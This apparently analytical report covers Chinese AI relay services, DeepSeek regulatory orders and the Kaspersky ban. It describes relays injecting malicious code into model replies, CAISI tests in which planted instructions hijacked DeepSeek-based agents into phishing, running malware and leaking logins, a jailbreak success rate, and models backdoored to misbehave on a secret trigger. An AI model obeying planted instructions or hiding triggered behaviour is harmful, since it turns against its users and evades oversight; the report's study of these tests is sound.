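The worst risk is that a relay operator can alter the model's reply, including the commands Claude Code is told to run. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and colleagues tested more than 400 relays. China News Weekly reports that nine of them injected malicious code and that one broke into a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet. Nine is about 2% of the relays tested, but the true share may be higher. Another operator told the magazine that some malicious programs lie dormant for a long time, and a short test could miss those.

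Anthropic geoblocked Claude to keep it from foreign rivals and hostile states, but this pushed some users to relays, where their activity is harder for Anthropic to monitor. Anthropic looks for misuse partly by comparing patterns across accounts, and a relay mixes many unrelated people's requests. Qian argues that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could hide behind a relay in the same way as a programmer who just wants Claude Code.

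### The warnings of June and July 2026

For a long time Beijing did little to stop any of this. Qian wrote in May that the government was not especially motivated to curb developers' access to American models, and MacCarthy says it implicitly tolerated the practice. Officials' attitudes may partly explain this. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told WIRED that Chinese policymakers object much less to American products than Americans do to Chinese ones.

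On 8 June the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, published a notice on relay services. 王 (2026) describes it in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV. The ministry first listed the attractions of relays, such as low prices, Chinese payment methods and a way round network and licensing limits. It then warned that some operators sold users' data, substituted weaker models or planted software that could control a customer's computer. It said some also sent data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose trade secrets or state secrets.

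The ministry advised people using foreign models to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details from what they send and change their access keys regularly, but it did not tell them to stop. The advice to choose authorised platforms was hard to follow for Claude, since Anthropic authorises nobody to sell it in China. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the notice as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to the businesses that connect them with users.

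Around the end of June, the security researcher Adnane Khan found a hidden check in Claude Code. According to 新智元, it ran when a user had connected the agent to a server other than Anthropic's, as relay customers do. The program then read the computer's time zone and, if it pointed to certain regions, marked its requests with small punctuation changes that a person was unlikely to notice. A relay hides its customer's address but normally forwards the text of the request, so the mark could still reach Anthropic.

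Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, confirmed the finding. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* quotes him as saying that the code was an experiment to counter distillation and account abuse by unauthorised resellers, and that the next day's release should remove it. Tom's Hardware says the experiment began in June, while 新智元 reports that Shihipar said it began in March. March is more plausible because the code was already in a version from April.

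Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, responded by banning Claude Code at work. According to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026), staff had to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July. Alibaba shouldn't have had access under Anthropic's ownership rule. The companies were already in a dispute because Anthropic had accused Alibaba in June of copying its models.

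The industry ministry's vulnerability database, NVDB, which had warned about OpenClaw in February, issued an alert about Claude Code on 8 July. It said a monitoring mechanism in the tool could send a user's location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without consent, according to Reuters. The alert covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between April and late June. NVDB told users to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the mechanism. It also urged organisations to restrict their programming tools' outside connections and monitor traffic on important networks.

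According to Chow, Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code. The reply was consistent with Anthropic's terms but didn't address the complaint about consent.

"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer. The mechanism Khan found instead passed on a little information about the user, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it gave Anthropic any new access. But Anthropic had put it in a product that can read files and run commands, and almost three months passed before an outsider exposed it. Governments that worry about what foreign suppliers might hide in their software now have a confirmed, though mild, example.

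NVDB's alert gave Chinese users the option to upgrade Claude Code and keep using it safely. This was odd advice from a government body, because China had never approved the tool and Anthropic did not allow its use there. Tom's Hardware took the advice as a tacit admission that people were using it. It also suggests that in July the ministry was not yet trying to remove the agent from Chinese computers altogether. MacCarthy, writing a week later, expected the warnings to be the start of a more serious crackdown.

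Meanwhile, Anthropic tightened its own controls. From late June it suspended many accounts that it linked to restricted regions, including team subscriptions, according to 新智元. It also set out to block access from those regions through foreign subsidiaries and cloud providers. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Ant had been using Claude Code through such workarounds.

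### Pressure on relay operators

The police had acted against at least one relay operator before the ministry's June notice. In May 2026 an operator in Shanghai, known online as Guapi, announced that his service was closing. He wrote that the police had detained him for 37 days for obtaining access to models illegally, that he was out on bail and that he expected a conviction. China News Weekly reports that he had repaid the proceeds, still faced a fine and could not refund his customers. The announcement alarmed other operators, and some shut down.

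钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a Chinese trade article of 18 August, describes how Guapi got started. He read a forum post that promised 100,000 yuan a month and built his relay in a few days. It took in more than 50,000 yuan in its third month. According to the article, by August the police were detaining ordinary operators one after another and others were deleting their social media accounts overnight, even as celebrities invested in the business. But the article opens with Guapi's case, and he was already out on bail in May. Without official figures, it is hard to know how many operators the police detained over the summer.

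Running a relay may not be a crime in itself. The operator who shared one account among dozens of people thought this was legal and blamed the industry's trouble on those who used stolen cards or registered accounts in bulk. But Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China News Weekly that reverse engineering a foreign platform to bypass its access controls could count as intrusion into a computer system under Chinese law. If courts agree, Chinese criminal law would protect the access controls of an American company that refuses to serve China.

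An operator called Tang Ke told the magazine that wholesalers had also begun to demand an internet business licence before they would supply a relay. Applicants need, among other things, a registered company with at least 1 million yuan in capital, which rules out most people who started with a few thousand yuan. Tang was building a new platform that would offer only models whose makers had authorised it. Under Anthropic's current rules, a legal Chinese relay like this could not offer Claude.

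### The trade in the autumn of 2026

Many relays were still running at the end of the summer. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that Team Cymru, which tracks malicious activity on the internet, confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. The rise may partly reflect better detection, and a count of servers doesn't show how many people use them. But many were in use in late August, when more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays in the United States over eight days and uploaded about 14 terabytes of data.

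Seventeen relays that sent traffic directly to Anthropic uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Markovic writes that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, which might mean distillation, though the researchers could not read the requests. Ordinary agents could produce a similar pattern, because many of them resend the whole conversation with every request.

The first relays that Team Cymru confirmed were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. This makes them hard to block by address, especially as operators can keep moving to new addresses. Team Cymru has given its list to the affected AI companies, which can use it to close accounts that connect from those relays.

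In early October, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an ordinary office building in Haidian, Beijing's technology district, where six of about 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other foreign models. The figure comes from one person who works there, but it doesn't suggest that all sellers in the capital were hiding.

### Who gave way

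Use in large companies was the easiest to reduce. A company like Alibaba can inspect its computers and discipline its staff, just as a state office can enforce a ban on OpenClaw. Anthropic can also trace the company's contracts and subsidiaries. Alibaba's ban and Anthropic's tighter controls have probably reduced open corporate use a good deal, though there are no figures for it. Employees can still use Claude Code on a private laptop through a relay account.

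Small sellers had less to lose, and the effect on them was more mixed. The arrest and the new licence checks drove some out of business and gave others a reason to stop advertising. The autumn figures suggest that many stayed or that newcomers replaced those who left.

Individual users faced the least pressure. None of the June and July warnings threatened them with punishment. Programmers are numerous and useful to Chinese companies, and a campaign against them would hurt the industry Beijing wants to build up.

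It makes sense for a government to go after sellers first. They are fewer than their customers, they have to advertise, and they take payment through Chinese apps that keep records. China could already use its registration duty and criminal law against them without making it an offence to use Claude. Closing one relay cuts off all of its customers, but they still want Claude, and another relay will usually sell them access.

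Pressure can also push resellers to move their business abroad. By October, some were setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to IANS, which relays press accounts of The Information's reporting. Chinese police have little power over companies registered in other countries, so it is up to Anthropic and Amazon to find out who owns them and where their customers are.

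## DeepSeek: data protection orders in Europe and South Korea, and the US federal ban

European regulators have had similar trouble reaching a company in China. DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, has no offices outside China, according to Italy's competition authority, AGCM. It launched its chatbot app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days.

DeepSeek's app and website send the user's text to servers in China. DeepSeek also publishes open weights, and programmers can connect its models to a harness such as OpenClaw to make an agent. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Berlin used data protection law against the consumer service. The United States banned DeepSeek from government computers, and the latest US order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models.

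### Italy's order of January 2025

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that it had already removed its app from Italian app stores. It also said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did not apply to it.

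In a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January it ordered two DeepSeek companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists the breaches. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data. The company stored the data in China without the security the GDPR requires, had no representative in the EU, and had not properly answered the authority's questions.

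The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores before the order took effect. The website still worked and existing users could log in, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of what it described as large-scale attacks on its service. The Garante addressed its order only to DeepSeek and did not tell Italian internet providers to block anything, so it was up to DeepSeek whether the website kept serving Italians. The order also had no effect on a firm in Milan that ran the weights on its own server, because DeepSeek receives no data from such a server.

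DeepSeek's current status in Italy is not entirely clear. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations*, a notice from a consumer advice centre, reports that the service returned after DeepSeek made commitments on data protection, but cites no decision by the Garante. The website does serve Italians, since in April 2026 AGCM (2026) described new warnings in Italian below its chat window.

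### South Korea and Berlin

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation. It also began by questioning DeepSeek, in late January 2025. In February DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law when it launched. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek agreed, and the app left Korean app stores on 15 February. As in Italy, the website and installed copies of the app kept working, so the commission advised users not to enter personal information.

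The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent and without disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The prompts users typed had gone to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the same group as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's interface, and had stopped sending it prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension began.

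Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. In May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from Germany, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. Because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as equivalent to European law, a company sending data there has to show that it has other safeguards. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not done so. DeepSeek did not comply.

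On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Such a report is weaker than an order because the platform decides for itself whether to act. But it must examine the report promptly, and it can become liable if it knowingly keeps hosting illegal content. No removal was widely reported afterwards. If both stores had removed the app, users in Germany could no longer have downloaded it from them and would probably have lost updates, but they could still have used the website.

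### Why EU law binds a company with no European office

The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, even free of charge. The Garante relied on this rule when it rejected DeepSeek's claim that European law did not apply.

DeepSeek had some basis for arguing that the GDPR did not apply to it. Under the law's explanatory text, a company is not covered merely because Europeans can open its website. It must intend to serve them, and regulators look for signs such as a local language or currency. DeepSeek had no Italian version of its terms. But developers choose the countries where app stores offer their apps, and DeepSeek had offered its app in Italy. It had also accepted Italian users, whose accounts still worked after it told the Garante that it was not in the Italian market.

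Having no European office can expose a company to more regulators. A company based in Dublin deals mainly with the Irish authority, which leads on cross-border EU cases. DeepSeek has no lead authority, so each national or regional regulator can act against it separately, as the Garante and Kamp did.

The EU's AI Act also binds foreign providers, but those that release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence do not have to appoint a representative in the EU unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This exemption could cover some of DeepSeek's models, leaving the EU with nobody local to contact about them. A European company that builds a DeepSeek model into its own product has its own duties under the Act, and regulators can reach it much more easily.

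### Collecting a fine

A GDPR fine can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Garante warned DeepSeek that it could face a fine and criminal penalties if it ignored the order.

Collecting a fine from DeepSeek would be difficult. The chatbot is free, so there may be no Italian income to seize, and the company has no premises in Italy. The Garante would need help from China, but courts in most countries do not enforce other states' penalties. The Garante had a similar problem with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company it fined €20 million in 2022. Clearview had no European office and also argued that EU law did not apply to it. European regulators have struggled to collect their fines from the company.

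Shutting down DeepSeek's servers is even less realistic, because Italian officials have no authority over machines in China. Italy could order its internet providers to block DeepSeek's website, but users could get around the block with VPNs, and it might also cut off unrelated sites. Italy could do little about copies of the model weights that Italians had already downloaded.

But DeepSeek cooperated with another Italian regulator, the competition and consumer protection authority AGCM. AGCM investigated whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models can present as fact. On 19 September 2025, DeepSeek's lawyers in Milan sent AGCM proposed commitments, which appear in AGCM's *DEEPSEEK/INFORMATIVA SU "ALLUCINAZIONI"* (2025). AGCM accepted them in December and closed the case without a fine.

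According to GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, DeepSeek agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian, add another for legal, medical and financial questions, and translate its terms. It also promised technical work to reduce hallucinations, and had 90 days to do all this. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that AGCM could reopen the case and fine DeepSeek up to €10 million if it did not comply. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the newspaper that the interface changes were easy but the technical improvements were harder to guarantee.

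In January DeepSeek told one Italian authority that it was not in the Italian market, but by September it was offering another a service adapted to Italian users. It may have responded differently largely because the two authorities wanted different things. A warning banner costs almost nothing, while keeping Italian users' data out of China would require new servers and probably a new company structure. South Korea's demands fell between the two, and DeepSeek met enough of them to get its app restored there. A regulator with little leverage can apparently still win changes that cost a company less than leaving the market.

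### Early bans on US government devices

In the United States, governments first restricted their own employees' use of DeepSeek. A Pentagon IT agency blocked the chatbot in January 2025, and the Navy and the Commerce Department banned it on work devices, according to *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026). Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee also banned it on state devices.

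Virginia's order of 11 February 2025 bars state employees from using DeepSeek on state devices and contractors from using it on equipment the state owns or leases. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* records that the governor cited possible access by the Chinese government and studies that found security flaws, including that the app sent data without encryption. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a further rule that forbids anyone to download or use DeepSeek through the state's wireless networks, so the ban also covers visitors using their own phones on those networks.

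These bans mostly covered the app and the website. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models on state devices. In December 2025 Congress passed a law barring DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Most civilian agencies still had no common rule.

### How a FASCSA order works

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) filled that gap with an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The Act grew out of a 2017 directive against products of the Russian company Kaspersky, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains. The procedure runs as follows:

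1. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, on which several agencies sit.
2. The council studies public and non-public information. It can recommend exclusion, which stops agencies from buying the product, or removal, which makes them replace what they already have.
3. The supplier receives notice of the recommendation and has 30 days to object.
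4. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.
5. The supplier can challenge an order in a federal appeals court in Washington.

The first order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act came in September 2025, when the US Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes how the Federal Acquisition Security Council and the three officials who can issue these orders divide the work.

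An order can reach private companies through their federal contracts. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a standard contract clause forbids contractors to supply a banned product or use it in performing the contract, and requires them to check a government website for new orders. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review warned that nobody had defined "use". A contractor that writes federal software with a banned coding agent is probably breaking the rule. It is less clear whether the rule applies if only the contractor's marketing department uses the agent.

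### The DeepSeek order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS did not make it public until 19 October. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length.

Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove these companies' products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back* (2026) puts the number of agencies at 102, including the Treasury and the State Department.

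An agency that wants to keep a product can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. It must give a compelling reason, such as harm to essential work, and describe any other safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order. Agencies presumably received it earlier, but a supplier whose product contained a DeepSeek model may not have known that its customer needed to apply.

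DHS gave several reasons for the order. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has wide powers to access private companies' systems. People who open an account hand over personal details, and DeepSeek may also track their devices. A federal employee who typed in sensitive material could give China useful intelligence. DHS also cited research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app, and it warned that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses.

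In Beijing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security and said China would protect its companies' rights. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*).

The order may have changed little on federal computers so far. ChinaTechNews found no public disclosure that any federal agency had been running DeepSeek's models in its systems. The order should stop agencies from adopting them later, perhaps inside another company's product.

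### Tools built on DeepSeek's models

Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that such products are hard to track. An agency can find the DeepSeek app by scanning its phones, and it can spot connections to DeepSeek's website in its network records. But it might also rent an agent for sorting benefit claims from a supplier in Ohio that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American company's servers. No data would go to China, and the agency would see only a connection to Ohio in its network records. It would have to ask the supplier which model the agent uses and rely on the answer, or require proof in the contract.

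The phrase "developed using" is also open to dispute. It clearly covers a product that runs a DeepSeek model, and perhaps a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's outputs. On the broadest reading, it could also cover an ordinary program written with a DeepSeek coding agent, even though nothing of DeepSeek's runs in the finished program. Suppliers will want to know which of these CISA counts, and a cautious one may avoid DeepSeek altogether.

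The federal order thus goes much further into the technology than the consumer measures did, though it binds far fewer people.

| Form of DeepSeek | Italy, January 2025 | South Korea, February 2025 | Berlin, June 2025 | US civilian agencies, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New app downloads | Withdrawn by DeepSeek | Suspended until 28 April 2025 | Request to Apple and Google to remove the app | Banned |
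| App already installed | Still worked for registered users | Still worked | Unaffected | Agencies must remove it |
| Website | Still worked | Still worked | Unaffected | Banned on agency systems |
| Downloaded weights | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Agencies must remove them |
| Other companies' tools built on the models | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Agencies must remove them or seek an exception |

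Private computers are outside the American order. Whether the United States should also restrict private use of Chinese models is a separate debate.

Most of DHS's reasons don't apply to the supplier in Ohio. The location of DeepSeek's servers, China's laws on access to data and the flaws in the iPhone app don't matter if the agency never connects to DeepSeek. The case against the Ohio agent therefore depends almost entirely on the warning about the models themselves.

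### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek agents

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of tests.

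CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply as much to an agent on an American server as to one in China.

One group of tests measured agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, which also threatens OpenClaw users. The testers give the agent an ordinary task, plant a harmful instruction in its data and check which it carries out. CAISI had earlier warned that many agents were vulnerable to hijacking.

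NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of AI agents in a simulated environment. Agents that ran on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Some sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, while others downloaded and ran malware or sent the user's login details to the attacker.

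This is a serious weakness for an office whose agent sorts incoming mail, and a criminal with no link to China could exploit it. CAISI also found that R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. That matters more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public than to an agency whose users are its own staff.

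The announcement was partly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results don't support such a broad claim, because the only foreign models CAISI tested came from one Chinese company. But the gap is large enough that the finding about these particular models is hard to dismiss.

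The models were also at least a year old by the time DHS published its order. CAISI's first evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, covered ability and cost but did not test for hijacking. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests (CAISI, 2026).

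### Origin ban or security standard

Being Chinese does not by itself appear to make a model vulnerable to hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model from Z.ai, a company founded in Beijing, and none of the attacks hijacked it. The agents worked in a simulated office, where CAISI hid attacks in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. The test covered four harmful tasks, and CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation.

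CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models in the test but not as long as the closed American ones. Part of the gap with the American models may exist because CAISI tested them with their companies' extra safeguards but ran the Chinese models without any, as a firm hosting them itself might. A careful supplier could add its own filters to the Chinese models.

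American models can also be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer.

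The hijacking evidence therefore supports a security standard much more strongly than it supports a ban based on origin. An agency could require every agent, American or Chinese, to pass a test like CAISI's before it is allowed to read outside email or use staff passwords. R1-0528 would probably fail, GLM-5.2 might pass for some jobs, and a weak American model would fail too. A standard would give DeepSeek a reason to make its models harder to hijack, whereas the FASCSA order excludes its next model however well it performs.

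A standard would cost agencies more to run than a ban on named suppliers. They would need new tests for each version of a model and for each harness, since permissions and filters affect what a hijacked agent can do. They would also have to repeat the tests, because attackers keep inventing new methods and a result may be out of date within months. Checking a supplier's name is simpler, unless someone has hidden the model inside another product.

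A developer could also, in principle, train a model to behave normally until it meets a secret trigger, and then misbehave. Hijacking tests can't measure this risk, and CAISI's hijacking results are not evidence that DeepSeek has done this. But no test can try every possible trigger, so an agency that distrusts the developer has some reason to avoid even a model that passes. That reason is strongest for an agent with access to sensitive systems and quite weak for one that summarises public documents on an isolated computer.

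An origin-based rule is easier to defend for DeepSeek's own app and website, because the servers' location and China's power to compel access are facts about the provider that no security test of the model would change. The Garante and Kamp objected to the consumer service because of those facts, but they could not remove it from private computers. DHS can probably keep the service off most federal computers.

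## Kaspersky: the US ban on foreign software with deep access to computers

The DeepSeek order covers only government systems, but the United States has also barred a foreign program from the private market. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow, from selling its software or providing updates to anyone in the country.

Antivirus software resembles an AI agent in the access it has and the control its maker keeps. The text of the ban, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), explains that Kaspersky's product runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can reach everything on the machine. Most agents have less access. The product's Kaspersky Security Network (KSN) feature sent suspicious files and details about the computer to the company, and the company could change what counted as suspicious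 from one day to the next.

### From federal offices to everyone

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to remove Kaspersky's products. Congress then passed a law banning their use by the federal government. IBM notes that some private companies followed voluntarily, including the large electronics retailer Best Buy. Everyone else could keep buying the software for almost seven more years.

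The 2024 order took effect in two stages. From 20 July, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for its antivirus and cybersecurity products. From 29 September, it could not send updates or run KSN on American computers, and nobody could resell the software in the United States or build it into another product. Training, consulting and reports on new threats stayed legal because they only provide information.

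Under the order, people who kept using the program would face no legal penalty but would assume all the risks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). Exempting users from penalties made the ban much easier to enforce, because the Commerce Department had to monitor one company and its resellers instead of individual users.

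### How the ICTS authority works

The order was Commerce's first use of its ICTS authority, the power to prohibit transactions in information and communications technology and services linked to foreign adversaries. The power comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019. In it, he declared a national emergency over foreign threats to the technology supply chain. The declaration allowed him to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1970s law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions during such an emergency.

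The Commerce Department has to identify a transaction before it can ban anything. The Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), which explains the current rules, defines "transaction" broadly to cover acquiring, importing, installing or using technology, as well as continuing activities such as software updates and hosting apps for download.

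The technology must also come from a person or company tied to a foreign adversary. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China, Russia and several other countries. Under the rule's text in AGORA's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* (2024), a company qualifies if it is headquartered or incorporated in one of these countries. A company based elsewhere qualifies if someone from an adversary country can control it, even through a minority stake.

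Finally, Commerce must find an "undue or unacceptable" risk of sabotage to American technology, of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or of some other unacceptable harm to national security or Americans' safety. The last category gives Commerce broad discretion.

Kaspersky's case went through these steps:

1. Another agency refers a case, or Commerce opens one itself. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky in August 2021.
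2. Commerce investigates and can demand documents. It sent Kaspersky a subpoena in May 2022 and met the company twice that year.
3. After consulting other agencies, Commerce sends the company an initial determination with its reasons and a proposed remedy. Kaspersky received one in October 2023.
4. The company can dispute the findings or propose safeguards. The current rules allow 30 days for this, and Commerce can add up to 30 more. Kaspersky submitted its answer in January 2024.
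5. Commerce seeks the other agencies' agreement and then prohibits the transactions, allows them, or allows them on conditions. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the ban on 14 June 2024, almost three years after the referral.

A company that violates an order can face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

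### The case against Kaspersky

Commerce justified the ban mainly by what Russia could make Kaspersky do. Russian law requires the company to cooperate with the FSB, the country's security service, and Kaspersky did not dispute this. Kaspersky could use its access to the kernel to search a customer's files, install malware or withhold updates from chosen targets. Commerce added that Kaspersky often learns of flaws in other companies' software early and knows which computers run that software. It could give this information to Russian hackers without putting anything harmful in its own code.

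Kaspersky replied that Commerce lacked a factual basis for a ban, and offered technical safeguards and changes to its American operations and staffing. Commerce rejected these proposals, partly because employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems. The detailed reasons are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge how good the proposed safeguards were.

The published text describes no case in which Kaspersky used its software against an American customer. Commerce also put three Kaspersky companies on an export-control list for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities, but its announcement gave no details of that cooperation. A foreign AI agent could easily meet the same standard for a ban, and other countries could apply that standard to American agents.

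A court might still find that an ICTS order goes beyond the law. Harrell points out that IEEPA predates the internet and does not clearly authorise every safeguard officials might want. In 2020 courts stopped Trump from using IEEPA to ban TikTok, partly because of its exception for informational materials. Courts also increasingly require Congress to clearly authorise major policies, and Harrell wants Congress to write the ICTS power into law. Kaspersky was probably an easier target than TikTok, because antivirus software carries little speech. In July 2024 Kaspersky announced that it would leave the American market.

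### The switch to UltraAV

On 5 September Kaspersky began telling its American customers that they would move to Pango Group, an American security company. Pango acquired roughly a million users, according to Axios' *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group* (2024). From 17 September, Windows users found that Kaspersky's program had deleted itself and installed Pango's UltraAV. Mac and mobile users had to install it themselves, according to Slashdot's *Kaspersky Defends Stealth Swap of Antivirus Software on US Computers*.

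SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* quotes a user who "nearly had a heart attack" on finding an unfamiliar program. Kaspersky had sent emails, but some customers missed them or said they never got one. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* reports that the software did not ask for consent, and that customers could avoid the switch only by cancelling their subscription. Some who removed UltraAV said it came back when they restarted the computer. Pango said that only a small number of customers had trouble uninstalling UltraAV and that it was releasing fixes.

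In its *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024), Pango said the automatic switch was meant to keep users protected. It told SecurityWeek that most people pay little attention to their antivirus software, so an extra step would have left many without protection. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the program couldn't show a message and give people a few days to refuse.

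UltraAV's scanning engine apparently came from an Indian company, Max Secure Software. Many Americans therefore lost one foreign-made program and got a partly foreign one they hadn't chosen, which also needed extensive access to their computers.

### What a vendor can do during a ban

Commerce had warned that Kaspersky could use its access to install malicious software on Americans' computers. Three months later, Kaspersky used that access to install a program called UltraAV without asking users. SC Media put the number of affected computers at nearly a million. UltraAV was a legitimate product, but a hostile company could have installed something worse. Commerce allowed updates until 29 September, so Kaspersky kept its access for 101 days after the ban was announced, when it had little US business left to lose.

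A shorter deadline would have reduced this risk but left customers less time to find a replacement. Another option would be to let the company send routine updates during the transition but require an outside reviewer to check anything larger.

Stopping updates also makes computers less secure. An antivirus program needs regular updates to recognise new malware, and Commerce had listed withheld updates as one of the dangers of relying on Kaspersky. After 29 September, any copy left installed could still read the whole machine but protected it less and less. The switch to UltraAV probably removed many more copies than the order alone would have.

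For an AI agent, the effect would depend on where its parts run. If the provider of a hosted model obeys a supply ban, the agent stops working at once, so in practice the supply ban is also a ban on use. A local harness would keep running with whatever flaws it had when the updates stopped. An early version of OpenClaw, for example, would keep the flaw that let a malicious website take over the agent. Downloaded weights would also keep any weakness to hijacking.

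### The connected vehicles rule

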